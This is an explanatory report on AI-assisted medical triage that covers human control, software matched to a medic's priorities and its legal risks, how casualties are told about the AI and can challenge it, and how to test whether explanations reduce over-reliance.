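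None of the explanations changed how much people trusted the robots. They also didn't significantly change the overall score for meaningful human control, which was the lowest of five measures. That score averaged 47% for the more independent robot and 51% for the other. The lowest measure was most often the participant's understanding of the robot.

Participants left most of the sensitive decisions to the more independent robot. When it kept a decision that the researchers thought a human should make, participants took over only 27% of the time on average. Only about half noticed any difference between the two robots, although one handed nearly four times as many decisions to the operator as the other. An operator who doesn't notice how much the software decides is unlikely to take over the decisions a human should make.

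Most participants rescued all the victims, and the explanations made no difference to the share rescued, so the study doesn't show that taking over more often led to better decisions. Adding consequences to a triage screen could still be useful. For casualty A, the tablet could show "If she waits: may die of hidden bleeding. If she goes first: two others wait 10 minutes longer." Verhagen and colleagues wrote their consequences by hand before the study, and clinicians would have to do this for each triage category. The text would remind the medic why the decision matters, but she would still need the breathing rate and pulse to judge whether the recommendation is right.

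### Software that shares the medic's priorities

To gain the medic's trust, DARPA's In the Moment programme tries to build software that decides as she would, rather than helping her to check a recommendation. It deals with decisions on which experts disagree, such as whether to stay with one casualty or search for others.

The developers need to know what the medic tends to favour. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of triage scenarios for finding this out. Each has a situation, a question and several possible decisions, which the researchers labelled as high or low in some attribute, such as aversion to risk. A medic's choices across many scenarios make up her profile. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), an account by one of the contractors, a language model then scores the options in a new case against these attributes,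 and a separate statistical model picks one. The reasons the language model writes may not reflect how it reached its scores, although Kitware calls the reasoning clear and understandable.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, present results from 64 military medical participants. The researchers had recruited 75, of whom 52 were combat medics. They measured four attributes:

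- merit focus: how far someone ranks casualties by their moral responsibility for the situation
- affiliation focus: how far someone favours casualties with closer ties to their own unit
- personal safety: how much weight someone gives to their own safety during triage
- search or stay: whether someone would rather look for more casualties or keep treating those already found

After answering the scenarios, each participant saw decisions by software that matched their profile closely, software that matched it poorly and an unadjusted baseline system, and rated how much they trusted each one. Participants trusted closer matches more, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. However, when asked to choose between the matched system and the baseline, participants picked the matched one 85% of the time.

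These two results are compatible, because someone who rates the matched system only slightly higher than the baseline may still pick it every time. The choice was also forced, so it can't show whether the medic would hand over a real decision to either system. It also can't show whether casualties would do better, since the scenarios deliberately had no right answer. Kitware also mentions an 85% figure, but that is DARPA's target for the share of decisions people delegate in the programme's second phase, which deals with cybersecurity, not triage.

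The British trials of October 2025 used the same methods. Dstl first measured participants' priorities in written scenarios and then in virtual reality. The measures covered merit focus, affiliation focus, and the quality of life and number of years a casualty could expect. Participants then chose whether to delegate to a "medic" without knowing it was an AI. Dstl reported no results in its March 2026 account. Even a strong result would leave open whether people would delegate as readily to a like-minded "medic" if they knew it was software.

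### Whether similarity can replace an explanation

The best argument for matching is that it takes none of the medic's time in the field. She can't read reasons for 120 recommendations an hour, but developers can measure her priorities weeks earlier. People also delegate to each other in this way. A surgeon who has worked with a colleague for ten years doesn't ask for an explanation each time they disagree about whom to operate on first. When the facts are clear and several answers are defensible, an explanation may add little beyond "I weigh this as you do".

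Often the facts aren't clear, and software with exactly the medic's priorities will still assign the wrong category if a sensor misreads the casualty's breathing. The surgeon also trusts her colleague because she has seen him examine patients correctly for years, and a questionnaire about priorities can't measure how well he does that.

Similarity between the medic and the software can even make errors harder to find. If a medic tends to underrate quiet casualties and the software shares this tendency, their ratings would seem to confirm each other. Software with different priorities would sometimes give a different rating, which could prompt her to reassess the casualty.

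Matching also creates a problem for casualties. Two people with the same wounds could get different places in the queue depending on whose profile is on the tablet, and the order might change when one medic relieves another. Human medics differ too, but a casualty who asked why she had waited would get a strange answer if the reason was a questionnaire the medic had filled in months before.

It is also doubtful whether matching gives the medic meaningful control. The software responds to her reasons, so it seems to satisfy the tracking condition. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) sets out an argument that this isn't enough, because full control requires a system to respond to normative reasons, which really count in favour of an action, and not just to whatever moves a particular person. A medic may be moved by friendship or anger, and software that copies her will reproduce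 the effect.

Similarity can therefore replace an explanation only in the narrow set of cases where someone has checked the facts and all the remaining options are medically and legally acceptable. In other cases, the medic still needs the findings.

### When the medic's preference is unlawful

Two of the attributes in these programmes, belonging to the medic's own unit and having been the victim rather than the attacker, raise a more serious problem because neither is a medical reason. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may decide who is treated first. Dstl's example of affiliation concerns casualties with comparable injuries, where the medic has to start with someone. Even then, she can start with the nearest one without asking about their unit.

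Measuring such preferences breaks no rule, and it is useful to know how common they are. The trouble starts when software acts on them. TNO's agent shows how much difference this can make, in a civilian setting. It gave each patient 1 to 3 points for symptoms and added a priority score between −1 and +1, based on fitness, age, profession, gender and marital status. A patient with 2 points or more could get a ward bed, and one with fewer went home. Van den Bosch and colleagues work through an example with a participant who favours older people, women, married people and care workers. Both patients have moderate symptoms and low fitness:

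| | Score with these preferences | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Single male librarian, 28 | 1.2: home | 2.0: ward |
| Married female nurse, 62 | 2.6: ward | 1.8: home |

The scores without preferences use the published formula's default values and assume that the nurse didn't catch the virus at work. One participant's preferences are enough to reverse the two patients' ranking, although their health hasn't changed.

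Military versions could do the same with rank. Phillips, Tanaka and Woods, in *An Approach for Visualizing Comparison of Human and AI Decision-Making*, model medics on attributes that include how much they put the mission first and how far they value some lives above others. One of their scenarios has an intelligence officer with an injured eye and a rapidly deteriorating soldier with a partly severed leg. They expect a medic who scores high on the mission attribute to be more likely to treat important people before the more seriously injured. Software that copied this medic could send help to the officer first, which the Convention forbids. Phillips and colleagues used synthetic data and didn't build such software.

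A medic most needs an explanation, and is least likely to ask for one, when the system's recommendation matches her own preference. If the screen showed "Before casualty B because he belongs to your unit", she could recognise the recommendation as unlawful. Without the reason, she sees only an order of treatment that feels right to her.

A buyer should therefore allow matching only on attributes that don't rank casualties by who they are. "Search or stay" qualifies. Personal safety does too, as long as the medic accepts the same danger for everyone. Expected quality and length of life are more doubtful. A prognosis is medical, but it doesn't measure urgency, and a preference for people expected to live longer would count against older casualties.

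The developers should fix the influence of unit, rank, nationality and blame at zero, whatever the medic's profile contains. Testers can check this by giving the software the same injuries twice and changing only the uniform or the description of who started the fight. The order of treatment should stay the same. The army can still use the measured preferences in training, where an instructor can show a medic that she tended to choose her own unit first and discuss it with her before she sorts real casualties.

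## Telling casualties that AI is involved and letting them challenge the result

If triage software copies a medic's preference for her own unit, a soldier from another unit may wait longer. He can't object unless he knows that software was used, and objecting is pointless unless somebody then examines him again. Casualties therefore need to be told about the software and given a way to challenge their triage category. Both take time from medics who have very little, and some ethicists doubt that patients need to be told.

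### Why tell casualties, and why not

The simplest reason to tell a casualty that AI was involved is respect. Software helped decide how long she would wait while injured, and most people would want to know that. Some ethicists think silence is wrong. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (Hatherley, 2025) quotes Frank Ursin and co-authors, who wrote that it "may amount to a form of deceit", though Hatherley disagrees with them.

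A casualty may also know something that the software doesn't take into account. Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, argues that doctors must sometimes warn patients that an AI's assumptions may not fit their situation. Suppose a woman breathes 32 times a minute and can't walk, but her pulse is only 95 because she takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. The invented formula from earlier gives her 38% and the category "delayed". If she knows that a computer is using her pulse to categorise her, she has a reason to mention the drug. But a medic who asks about medicines will learn this faster, so the argument is strongest when no medic is there to ask.

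Patients are unlikely to guess that software is involved. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, a survey at an American hospital for low-income patients, found that only 40% of respondents had heard of AI that predicts illness or death, though the response rate was just 5%. If people learn about the software from a lawsuit after somebody has died, they will probably trust the service less than if it had told them at the start.

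Telling casualties that AI is involved could delay triage. A 20-word notice takes about eight seconds to say, or four minutes for thirty casualties. However, a medic can say it while she attaches the tag, and a robot can say it without using any of her time. The risk of delay is a good reason to keep the notice short, or to give it later when someone is bleeding heavily.

Telling casualties that AI is involved could also alarm them. Kusterbeck, a medical journalist, quotes an ethicist who warns that long consent procedures can confuse patients and make them more anxious. A one-sentence notice should do less harm than a consent form, especially if it also covers what casualties can do.

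Telling a casualty that AI is involved can be useful even though, as critics also point out, she has no real choice about it. She can still report that she feels worse, and some people value knowing even when they can't do anything about it. Telling her is also different from asking her permission, which clinicians probably don't need for every tool they use. In the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, one participant asked whether a surgeon should need permission for each type of suture. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* argues that autonomy doesn't give patients an unrestricted right to decide which thinking aids a clinician uses.

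If every tool needs a notice, people will stop paying attention to the notices. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes clinic forms so long that patients rarely read or understand them. An ambulance service can avoid this by giving individual notices only for software that affects a casualty's priority or treatment. Most of the heart patients in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* wanted to know about AI in their care, but some didn't mind not being told about minor uses like scheduling.

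Hatherley's most interesting objection is that disclosure can protect the hospital instead of patients. If a tool works badly for some patients, the hospital should fix it or stop using it, but telling them about the risk could let the hospital claim that they accepted the risk. A triage notice should therefore never include a signature or a waiver. Hatherley asks only whether clinicians do something wrong by staying silent, so a hospital can accept his argument and still decide that telling people is better.

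### What patients want and how they react

Most Americans say they want to be told when AI is used in their health care. *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* reports a survey of 2,021 adults, in which 62.7% said it was "very true" that being notified is important to them. Only 4.8% didn't find it important. According to Psychiatric News (2024), the researchers concluded that the question is now when and how to notify patients, not whether to. That goes a bit far, because the survey covered health care in general, and people who want a notice at a routine appointment may not want one while they are struggling to breathe.

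Patients may want to be told about AI more than they want the right to refuse it. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, surveyed 21 members of patient advisory councils at an American hospital network and interviewed 20 of them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the members rated "all patients should be informed" at 4.48 but an option to opt out at 3.33. They wanted to hear about AI well before any urgent situation. Nearly all were white and most had university degrees, so other patients may feel differently. Some patients don't care whether they are told. "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me," a patient said in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*.

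When people learn that AI is involved, they trust the advice slightly less. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) ran two experiments in which 2,280 people saw the same answers to medical questions, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or an AI whose answer a doctor had revised. Participants found the answers less reliable and less empathetic with either AI label than with the doctor label, and in the second experiment they were also less willing to follow them. Saying that a doctor had revised the AI's answer didn't help. The differences were small, about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations or slightly more.

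The same team found a similar effect on doctors' reputations. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 American adults saw advertisements for family doctors. Their willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 out of 5 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, and 3.16 when it said that the doctor used AI for diagnosis. Saying that the doctor used AI for paperwork also lowered it, to 3.32. Unlike someone choosing a doctor from an advertisement, a casualty at the roadside can't compare doctors.

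*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) came closer to triage. Its 1,502 American participants read cases that included a person with chest discomfort, and saw advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Across this case and one about diet, the human's advice scored 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, against 3.13 and 3.21 for the two AI sources. In the chest case, some participants read advice to go to the emergency room, and others read that a heart attack was unlikely and the person should treat acid reflux. The reassuring advice scored 0.48 points lower, whoever gave it. "You can wait" is therefore harder to believe, even from a human, so a casualty who is told to wait needs an explanation more than one who is treated first does.

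The content of the notice can change what people do next. In the survey experiment *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, telling people that a health professional oversees an AI device raised the odds that they would use it by 47% and lowered the odds that they would seek a second opinion by 25%. The second effect is a danger in triage. If casualties are told that a medic decides, but the medic only taps "Confirm" every few seconds, those who should ask for another check may be discouraged from doing so.

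Almost none of this research involved casualties in emergencies. The experiments used healthy volunteers who imagined somebody else's problem. The review *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* includes a Swedish interview study about AI-based triage, but that study involved 12 patients and 14 professionals in primary care. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* surveyed medical and non-medical professionals, rather than patients, about patients' confidence in AI triage.

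At the end of Reis and colleagues' second experiment, 137 people, or about one in ten, couldn't correctly name the source of the advice they had just read, and the researchers excluded them. Casualties will probably miss or forget a spoken notice more often than these people, who were sitting calmly at a computer, so somebody should repeat it later.

### Testing Mello's criteria on triage

Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed a way to decide which tools need a notice in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025. They were writing mainly about tools with human oversight, as Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) explains. A hospital asks two things about each tool:

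- How great is the risk of physical harm, once the chance that somebody catches an error is taken into account?
- Can the patient do anything useful with the information, either by opting out or by changing their behaviour to protect themselves?

If both answers are high, the hospital should ask for consent. If only one is high, it should notify the patient, and if neither is, it needn't do anything. Applied to triage, the test gives these results:

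| Tool and person | Risk of harm | What the person can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest alert, caller on the line | Fairly low, because a false alert mostly brings extra help | Almost nothing | Neither |
| Software that suggests a nurse line instead of an ambulance | High, because a sick caller may wait for hours | Object, or call back | Consent |
| Urgency level in an emergency department | High for a very ill patient whom it rates too low | Ask for triage without it, or report getting worse | Consent |
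| Robot's pin, conscious casualty | High | Call out or correct a finding, but hardly opt out | Consent |
| Robot's pin, unconscious casualty | High | Nothing | Notification |

The test gives roughly the right result for the cardiac arrest alert. Public information is enough in that case, because interrupting the caller to discuss the software could delay chest compressions. The test also identifies the nurse line as a case where the caller should hear about the software before the transfer.

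Asking a disaster casualty for consent makes little sense, however, because she can correct a finding but can't realistically refuse triage by the robot. The test treats opting out and speaking up as the same kind of agency, but in triage it is better to separate them. This means asking for consent when a casualty can refuse the tool without losing out, and telling her what to say and to whom when she can only speak up.

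In an emergency department, nurses can ask patients whether they accept triage with AI support, but spending 20 seconds on this with each of 200 patients a day takes over an hour of triage time. A notice at the door saying that patients can ask for triage without the software could replace the question and save most of that time, as long as refusing doesn't put them at the back of the queue.

Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* criticises the framework on other grounds. Human review is supposed to lower the risk, but Mello and her co-authors admit that automation bias can undermine it. Evidence from triage supports this doubt, since dispatchers in Spangler's study followed low-confidence recommendations about as often as high-confidence ones. A service therefore shouldn't drop the notice just because a person approves each recommendation. The paper also questions whether overwhelmed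 patients can check an AI's work. A bleeding casualty can't audit a model, but she can report that her leg is wet or that breathing has become harder, and the notice should ask only for observations like these.

Stein and colleagues propose three levels: disclosure, assent (a simple yes) and full informed consent. They would require full consent for tools that are highly prone to automation bias, which probably include many triage tools. Full consent means discussing risks, benefits and alternatives, which nobody can do with thirty casualties. It is easier to tell people about AI in advance, as their study participants wanted. Disclosure can also be a legal requirement. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, Italy requires it whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

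### What to say, and when

Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* lists six things to disclose: that an AI tool is in use, what it does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's role is, why the organisation believes it improves care, how the organisation monitors its performance, and any choices the patient has. These won't all fit into one sentence at the roadside, but they can be spread over four moments.

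| When | Who | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Before any emergency | Health service or unit medical officer | "Our triage staff use a computer program that suggests how urgent each case is. A person decides. If you get worse while you wait, tell any member of staff and someone will check you again." |
| At contact | Medic, nurse or robot | "A computer is helping me decide who goes first, but I make the decision, so tell me if you get worse." |
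| On the tag or record | Medic or nurse | "AI used. Told: yes / no / not able. Examined by ___ at ___." |
| Once the person is safe | Nurse or doctor with the record open | An account of the recommendation, the reasons and what the staff did |

The advance notice can be on a website, in the waiting room and in leaflets for local groups. It should also give the tool's error rates and the name of the office that answers questions, because these won't fit anywhere else. Many people will never read it, so it can't replace the sentence at contact. Stein and colleagues quote a participant who thought "one disclosure is fine per setting", which might be enough for someone who visits the same clinic every month but isn't enough for a passer-by caught in an explosion.

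Soldiers are easier to brief in advance. A medical officer could tell them: "If you're hit, a drone may film you and sensors may send your pulse to the medic. Software suggests who needs help first, and the medic decides. If it has missed a wound, point to it." They should also practise asking for another check and hear the drone overhead, because a wounded soldier who has never encountered it might think it was there to attack him.

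What the medic first tells a casualty has to be true. "I make the decision" is false if crews act on recommendations that nobody has confirmed. The medic should instead say, "A computer has suggested the order, and we haven't checked everyone yet." This is less comforting, but it gives the casualty a good reason to speak up.

The mark on the tag shows the next crew whether they still need to inform the casualty. "Not able" covers people who were unconscious, deafened or too distressed to listen. That mark should lead to a task in the hospital record so that someone tells the casualty later, or tells a relative if the casualty dies.

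The formula rated casualty A "immediate" by a narrow margin. At the scene, she needs only "You're breathing fast and your heart is racing, so you're going first." Once she is safe, a nurse could tell her:

> "You were breathing 32 times a minute, your heart was beating 124 times a minute, and you couldn't walk. Our computer program adds up signs like these, and it suggested treating you straight away. The result was close, because with a pulse of 120 or less, it would have suggested that you could wait. The medic counted your pulse by hand, looked for bleeding, which the program doesn't do, and agreed that you should go first."

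This takes about half a minute. The nurse should say the last sentence only if the record shows that the medic did these things. The nurse should leave out log-odds and the 67%, which casualty A could easily mistake for her chance of survival.

If her pulse had been 118, the conversation at the scene would have been harder. The medic might say, "Your breathing is fast, but your pulse is below the program's limit and I can't find any heavy bleeding, so two people are going before you. I'll check you again in ten minutes. Call me sooner if you feel faint or can't get your breath." The medic should promise to check again in ten minutes only if she can do so.

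### When the usual sentence doesn't work

An unconscious casualty can't be told that AI is involved, so the medic marks the tag and moves on. If a relative is there, the medic should ask about medicines and existing illnesses before mentioning the AI, because the answers may change the triage category. A relative who objects to the AI can ask for a human examination but shouldn't be able to stop the triage.

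With a child, the medic talks to the parent and gives the child a simpler version, such as "This machine helps me see who needs me first." The parent may also need to hear that the tool wasn't made for children. Many healthy babies breathe 32 times a minute with a pulse of 124, and they can't walk or obey commands. The invented formula would give such a baby a 92% probability of needing a life-saving intervention. Telling the parent doesn't correct that error, so the medic should use a method designed for children instead.

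For a casualty who speaks another language, a tablet can play a recorded sentence that a translator has checked, and pictures help too. The medic should then test commands with gestures, because a man who doesn't understand "squeeze my hand" may look as if he has a head injury. If he breathes fast and can't walk, the formula gives him 38%, or 79% if the medic also records that he doesn't obey commands. That mistake would move him ahead of someone who needs help more.

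A captured enemy has as much right as anyone else to be told about the AI, and more reason to be afraid. The medic or an interpreter could say, "This computer helps us see whose wounds are most urgent. It isn't for interrogation." The army must make sure this is true. ATRACT's checklist warns that the drone must not become an intelligence source in breach of the Geneva Conventions. It also gives an example that every medic should know, in which a badly wounded civilian has priority over a less seriously wounded allied soldier. The army can tell the prisoner that AI is involved without revealing how the model works or where the drone is.

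A panicking caller needs instructions before an explanation of the AI. If the software only listens for signs of cardiac arrest, public information and a follow-up text message can explain it. If the software has suggested a nurse line, the dispatcher should say so before transferring the call: "The computer suggests a nurse instead of an ambulance, and I agree. If that sounds wrong to you, or he gets worse, tell me now." The caller may then remember that the patient fainted an hour ago, and he knows he can question the decision while an ambulance is still available.

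### Robots and drones with no human nearby

A robot that reaches a casualty alone has to give the notice itself. It could say, "I'm a robot. My computer helps the medics choose who gets help first, but a medic decides. If you get worse, shout or wave." This message takes about ten seconds. Unlike the robot dog in the DARPA exercise, it doesn't promise that a medic will come "soon", which might lead a trapped person to wait instead of trying to attract attention. The instruction to shout or wave is useful only if someone or something can notice the response.

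Research on rescue robots offers little help with the wording. The review *HRI Challenges Influencing Low Usage of Robotic Systems in Disaster Response* (2024) recommends designing robots around the needs of victims as well as rescuers. The thesis *Integrating Affective Expressions into Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue to Improve Human-Robot Communication* tested robots that signal with coloured lights, but it focused on rescue workers. In an online study with 151 people, those who saw the lights judged the disaster scene more accurately. A casualty who doesn't know what the colours mean might think a red light signals danger or bad news about her own chances.

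The multi-robot model in *PA-SaR* (2026) represents a victim's willingness to follow a robot as a number between 0 and 1. If the robot stands still for too long, the model resets the baseline for this number to zero. This may be a reasonable assumption, but it is not a measurement of how injured people behave, so a designer can't use it to decide how long a robot may stop and talk.

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* proposes that an evacuation robot must not block exits or slow people down by attracting their interest, and should be understandable to as diverse a population as possible. A triage robot should likewise speak only when it is close to a casualty, because people who can walk may otherwise gather around it. A drone is harder to hear, so it might drop a card or a small radio, though nobody knows how casualties would react.

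A live human voice is often the best solution. Robohub's *The future of rescue robotics* mentions telepresence, in which a distant person interacts with victims through the robot. One medic could speak to several trapped people in turn, ask about pain and bleeding, and explain who decides. If the connection fails, the robot should play the recorded message and mark the casualty as "not yet spoken to by a human".

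### What counts as a second look

ATRACT's checklist includes an appeal by re-triage, but this achieves nothing if the drone only reruns the same model on the same data. A language model might give a different answer on the second attempt, but only by chance. Lee and colleagues also ask for mechanisms to reproduce a triage assessment. An investigator needs these to find out what happened, but reproducing a mistaken assessment does not correct it.

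A useful review brings in something that the original recommendation didn't have:

| Kind of review | What it can discover | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same data | A software crash or a damaged file | Nearly everything else |
| Same sensors, new readings | A change in the casualty; a brief disturbance | A sensor that is always wrong |
| Measurement by hand | A faulty sensor | Injuries the formula doesn't consider |
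| Full human examination | Bleeding, pain, medicines, a wrong assumption | The examiner's own mistakes |
| Second assessor who hasn't seen the category | The first medic's mistakes or bias | Anything neither of them can see |

Even a measurement by hand needs care. Counting for 15 seconds and multiplying by four is quick, but one missed beat turns casualty A's pulse of 124 into 120, which moves her to "delayed". If the medic counts for 30 seconds, one missed beat gives 122, which is still above the limit, so the longer count is better for reviewing a borderline case.

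The software can't take some facts into account. A casualty can tell the medic that she takes beta-blockers, for example, but the formula has no field for medication, so entering her data again won't change the result. The medic has to override the category and write down why.

A correction can also lower someone's priority. Suppose casualty A used a wheelchair before the crash. Her inability to walk is then not evidence of injury, and without it the formula gives her 45% and the category "delayed". But she is still breathing fast with a racing pulse, so the medic should not downgrade her without examining her first. Otherwise people would learn that being honest can lower their priority.

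To avoid anchoring, the second assessor should choose a category before seeing the first assessor's choice. If the two disagree, the more urgent category can apply until a senior medic decides, unless that would take the last ambulance from someone whose need nobody disputes.

### Who can ask, and how quickly someone must answer

The casualty, a relative, a bystander, a colleague or any member of the medical team should be able to ask for re-triage. Bystanders are often the first to notice that somebody has stopped talking. They can ask only for a check on the person concerned, not for a stranger's medical details or for someone else to be moved down the queue.

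The answer has to come while it can still change the order. These times are suggestions, and a service should test them in exercises:

| What the person reports | When someone should check |
|---|---|
| Trouble breathing, fresh heavy bleeding, or someone becoming hard to wake | Within a minute |
| Another new symptom, or a wrong fact | Within ten minutes |
| Disagreement with the order, but nothing new | In the next round of checks, and before the next ambulance leaves |
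| A question or complaint after treatment | Within days, from the hospital or unit |

If nobody can check in time, the medic should say so and tell the casualty or a helper what to watch for. Asking for a check should never move someone to the back of the queue. Someone other than a medic, such as a firefighter or a lightly injured volunteer, can take the request, ask "What has changed?" and pass on the answer.

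Letting casualties challenge their triage category risks giving the loudest people all the attention. A man with a broken leg may shout every two minutes while the woman beside him quietly bleeds into her abdomen. His request should therefore get him an examination, but his category should change only if the medic finds a medical reason. If he asks again without a new symptom, he should wait for the next round.

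The medic can also alternate between checks that people request and checks on whoever has gone longest without one. If twenty people are waiting and a full check takes 45 seconds, a round takes 15 minutes, and six extra requests would lengthen it by four and a half minutes. Alternating adds no further time, because the people who didn't ask needed a check anyway, and it means they don't have to wait until all six requests are done.

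Unconscious people, small children and anyone who can't communicate need checks at fixed intervals without having to ask. So do casualties the medics have classed as expectant. They should all be re-triaged as soon as more medics or ambulances arrive.

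## Testing whether the explanations work and keeping records

A buyer has to test the explanations before the tool sorts real people. Inspecting the screen doesn't show whether its explanations will help medics catch mistakes, and reading a notice doesn't show whether an injured person will understand it. Medics may follow more bad advice because it comes with reasons, and casualties may wrongly believe that the computer is monitoring them. Once the tool is in use, the buyer also has to keep records of how it performs.

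### What to show before use

The test should compare the tool with explanations to the same tool without them. If the vendor compares it with having no tool at all, the recommendations alone could account for any improvement. The buyer should look for evidence of four things:

| Claim | Good measure | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Operators understand the explanation | They can state the main reason and what data is missing, and predict the category if one finding changes | "Was the explanation clear?" |
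| They catch more of the AI's errors | Share of wrong recommendations they reject | Overall accuracy |
| They don't reject more correct advice | Share of correct recommendations they accept | Stated trust |
| They lose no time that matters | Minutes until each immediate casualty gets treatment | Seconds spent on the screen |

A two-minute delay would hardly matter in a quiet emergency department, but a bleeding casualty might not survive it. The buyer should decide before the test how much delay is acceptable for the setting, because afterwards it is tempting to call any delay small. The explanation must also have passed the faithfulness checks, since operators can fully understand an explanation that is false.

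### Why satisfaction and trust ratings are poor evidence

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people used explanations from real AI models, eleven of them in emergency medicine.

| What the researchers measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Trust | About 30 |
| How well users did the task | 23 |
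| How quickly they did it | 12 |
| Satisfaction | 11 |
| Reliance | 2 |

In 17 of the studies that assessed understanding, researchers only asked participants how well they understood, which people tend to overestimate. Only two studies used questionnaires to test participants' understanding of how the model worked.

The figure for reliance may understate how many studies measured it, because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define reliance as willingness to hand the decision to the AI. Another ten studies measured how often people changed their minds after seeing the explanation or agreed with the AI. But changing one's mind is only good if the AI was right, and the review's list of properties doesn't include the share of AI errors that users caught. Many of the studies were also too small to measure this. The studies had 34.5 participants on average, and about half of the purely quantitative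 ones had 16 or fewer.

A medic may be satisfied simply because they like the layout. Trust seems more relevant, but a high trust rating is only desirable if the tool is trustworthy. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no choice. Reported reliance is also distinct from actual reliance, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured both to see how they are related. Ratings can still help a buyer predict whether nurses will use the tool at all.

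### A test in which accuracy rises and safety falls

Suppose two similar groups of medics each make 200 decisions between "immediate" and "delayed". The tool is right 160 times and wrong 40 times. These are invented results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed | 144 of 160 (90%) | 152 of 160 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 28 of 40 (70%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
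| Errors caught | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Right decisions overall | 156 of 200 (78%) | 158 of 200 (79%) |

With the explanations, medics followed more of the AI's advice, both good and bad, but got no better at telling the two apart. They accepted eight more correct recommendations and six more wrong ones. Accuracy rose only because most of the advice was good, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that the explanations improve accuracy. But if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the explanations do more harm than good.

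The gain also disappears if the tool is less accurate in the field. With a tool that is right 70% of the time, the same habits would lower the medics' accuracy from 72% to 71%. They break even when the tool is right 75% of the time. A tool trained on actors could easily fall below that in a real disaster.

Real experiments have produced milder versions of this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of decisions in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. People whose explanations included examples were better at accepting correct advice than people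 whose explanations were based on features, but worse at rejecting wrong advice than people who got no explanation.

The invented test is too small to prove that explanations made medics miss more errors. With only 40 wrong recommendations per group, the plausible effect of explanations ranges from 33 points worse to 3 points better. If explanations really lowered the share of errors medics caught by 15 points, a test of this size would detect the drop only a little more than one time in three. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). That would take about 120 wrong recommendations per group, or 600 decisions if the tool is right 80% of the time.

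This calculation assumes that every decision is independent, but decisions by the same medic aren't, because a trusting medic will follow one error after another. Suppose each medic sees 12 wrong recommendations, and her decisions about them have a correlation of 0.1. The required number of wrong recommendations grows by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.1, or 2.1, to about 250. The buyer therefore needs 21 medics per group instead of 10, and adding medics helps more than giving the same medics more cases.

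Having each medic work both with and without explanations reduces the effect of differences between medics, as long as she sees different casualties each time and the order is random. But what she learns from the explanations may carry over to the cases without them.

### Measuring what the advice changed

Of the 28 wrong recommendations that medics followed without explanations, some may have matched what they already thought. To find out, the tester can record each medic's own category before she sees the advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out two formulas for this, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

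- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person changed to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose that in both groups, the medics were wrong at first in 40 of the 160 cases in which the AI was right, and right at first in 24 of the 40 cases in which it was wrong. Suppose also that no medic changed an answer that matched the AI's. With explanations, relative AI reliance rises from 24 of 40 (60%) to 32 of 40 (80%), but relative self-reliance falls from 12 of 24 (50%) to 6 of 24 (25%). When the AI was wrong, the medics without explanations made 28 mistakes. They would have made 16 of these without any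 advice, so the AI's advice caused only 12. With explanations, it caused 18.

The puzzle experiments showed that asking people for a first answer, before they see the AI's recommendation, can itself reduce over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this two-step method. If the finished tablet shows its recommendation straight away, the main test should do the same, and a smaller second test can collect first answers.

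### Making the test resemble the work

In 20 of those 22 experiments, the participants were mostly laypeople or online workers, so a buyer can't assume that trauma nurses would behave the same way. The test needs to involve people who will use the tool and include errors like those the tool will make.

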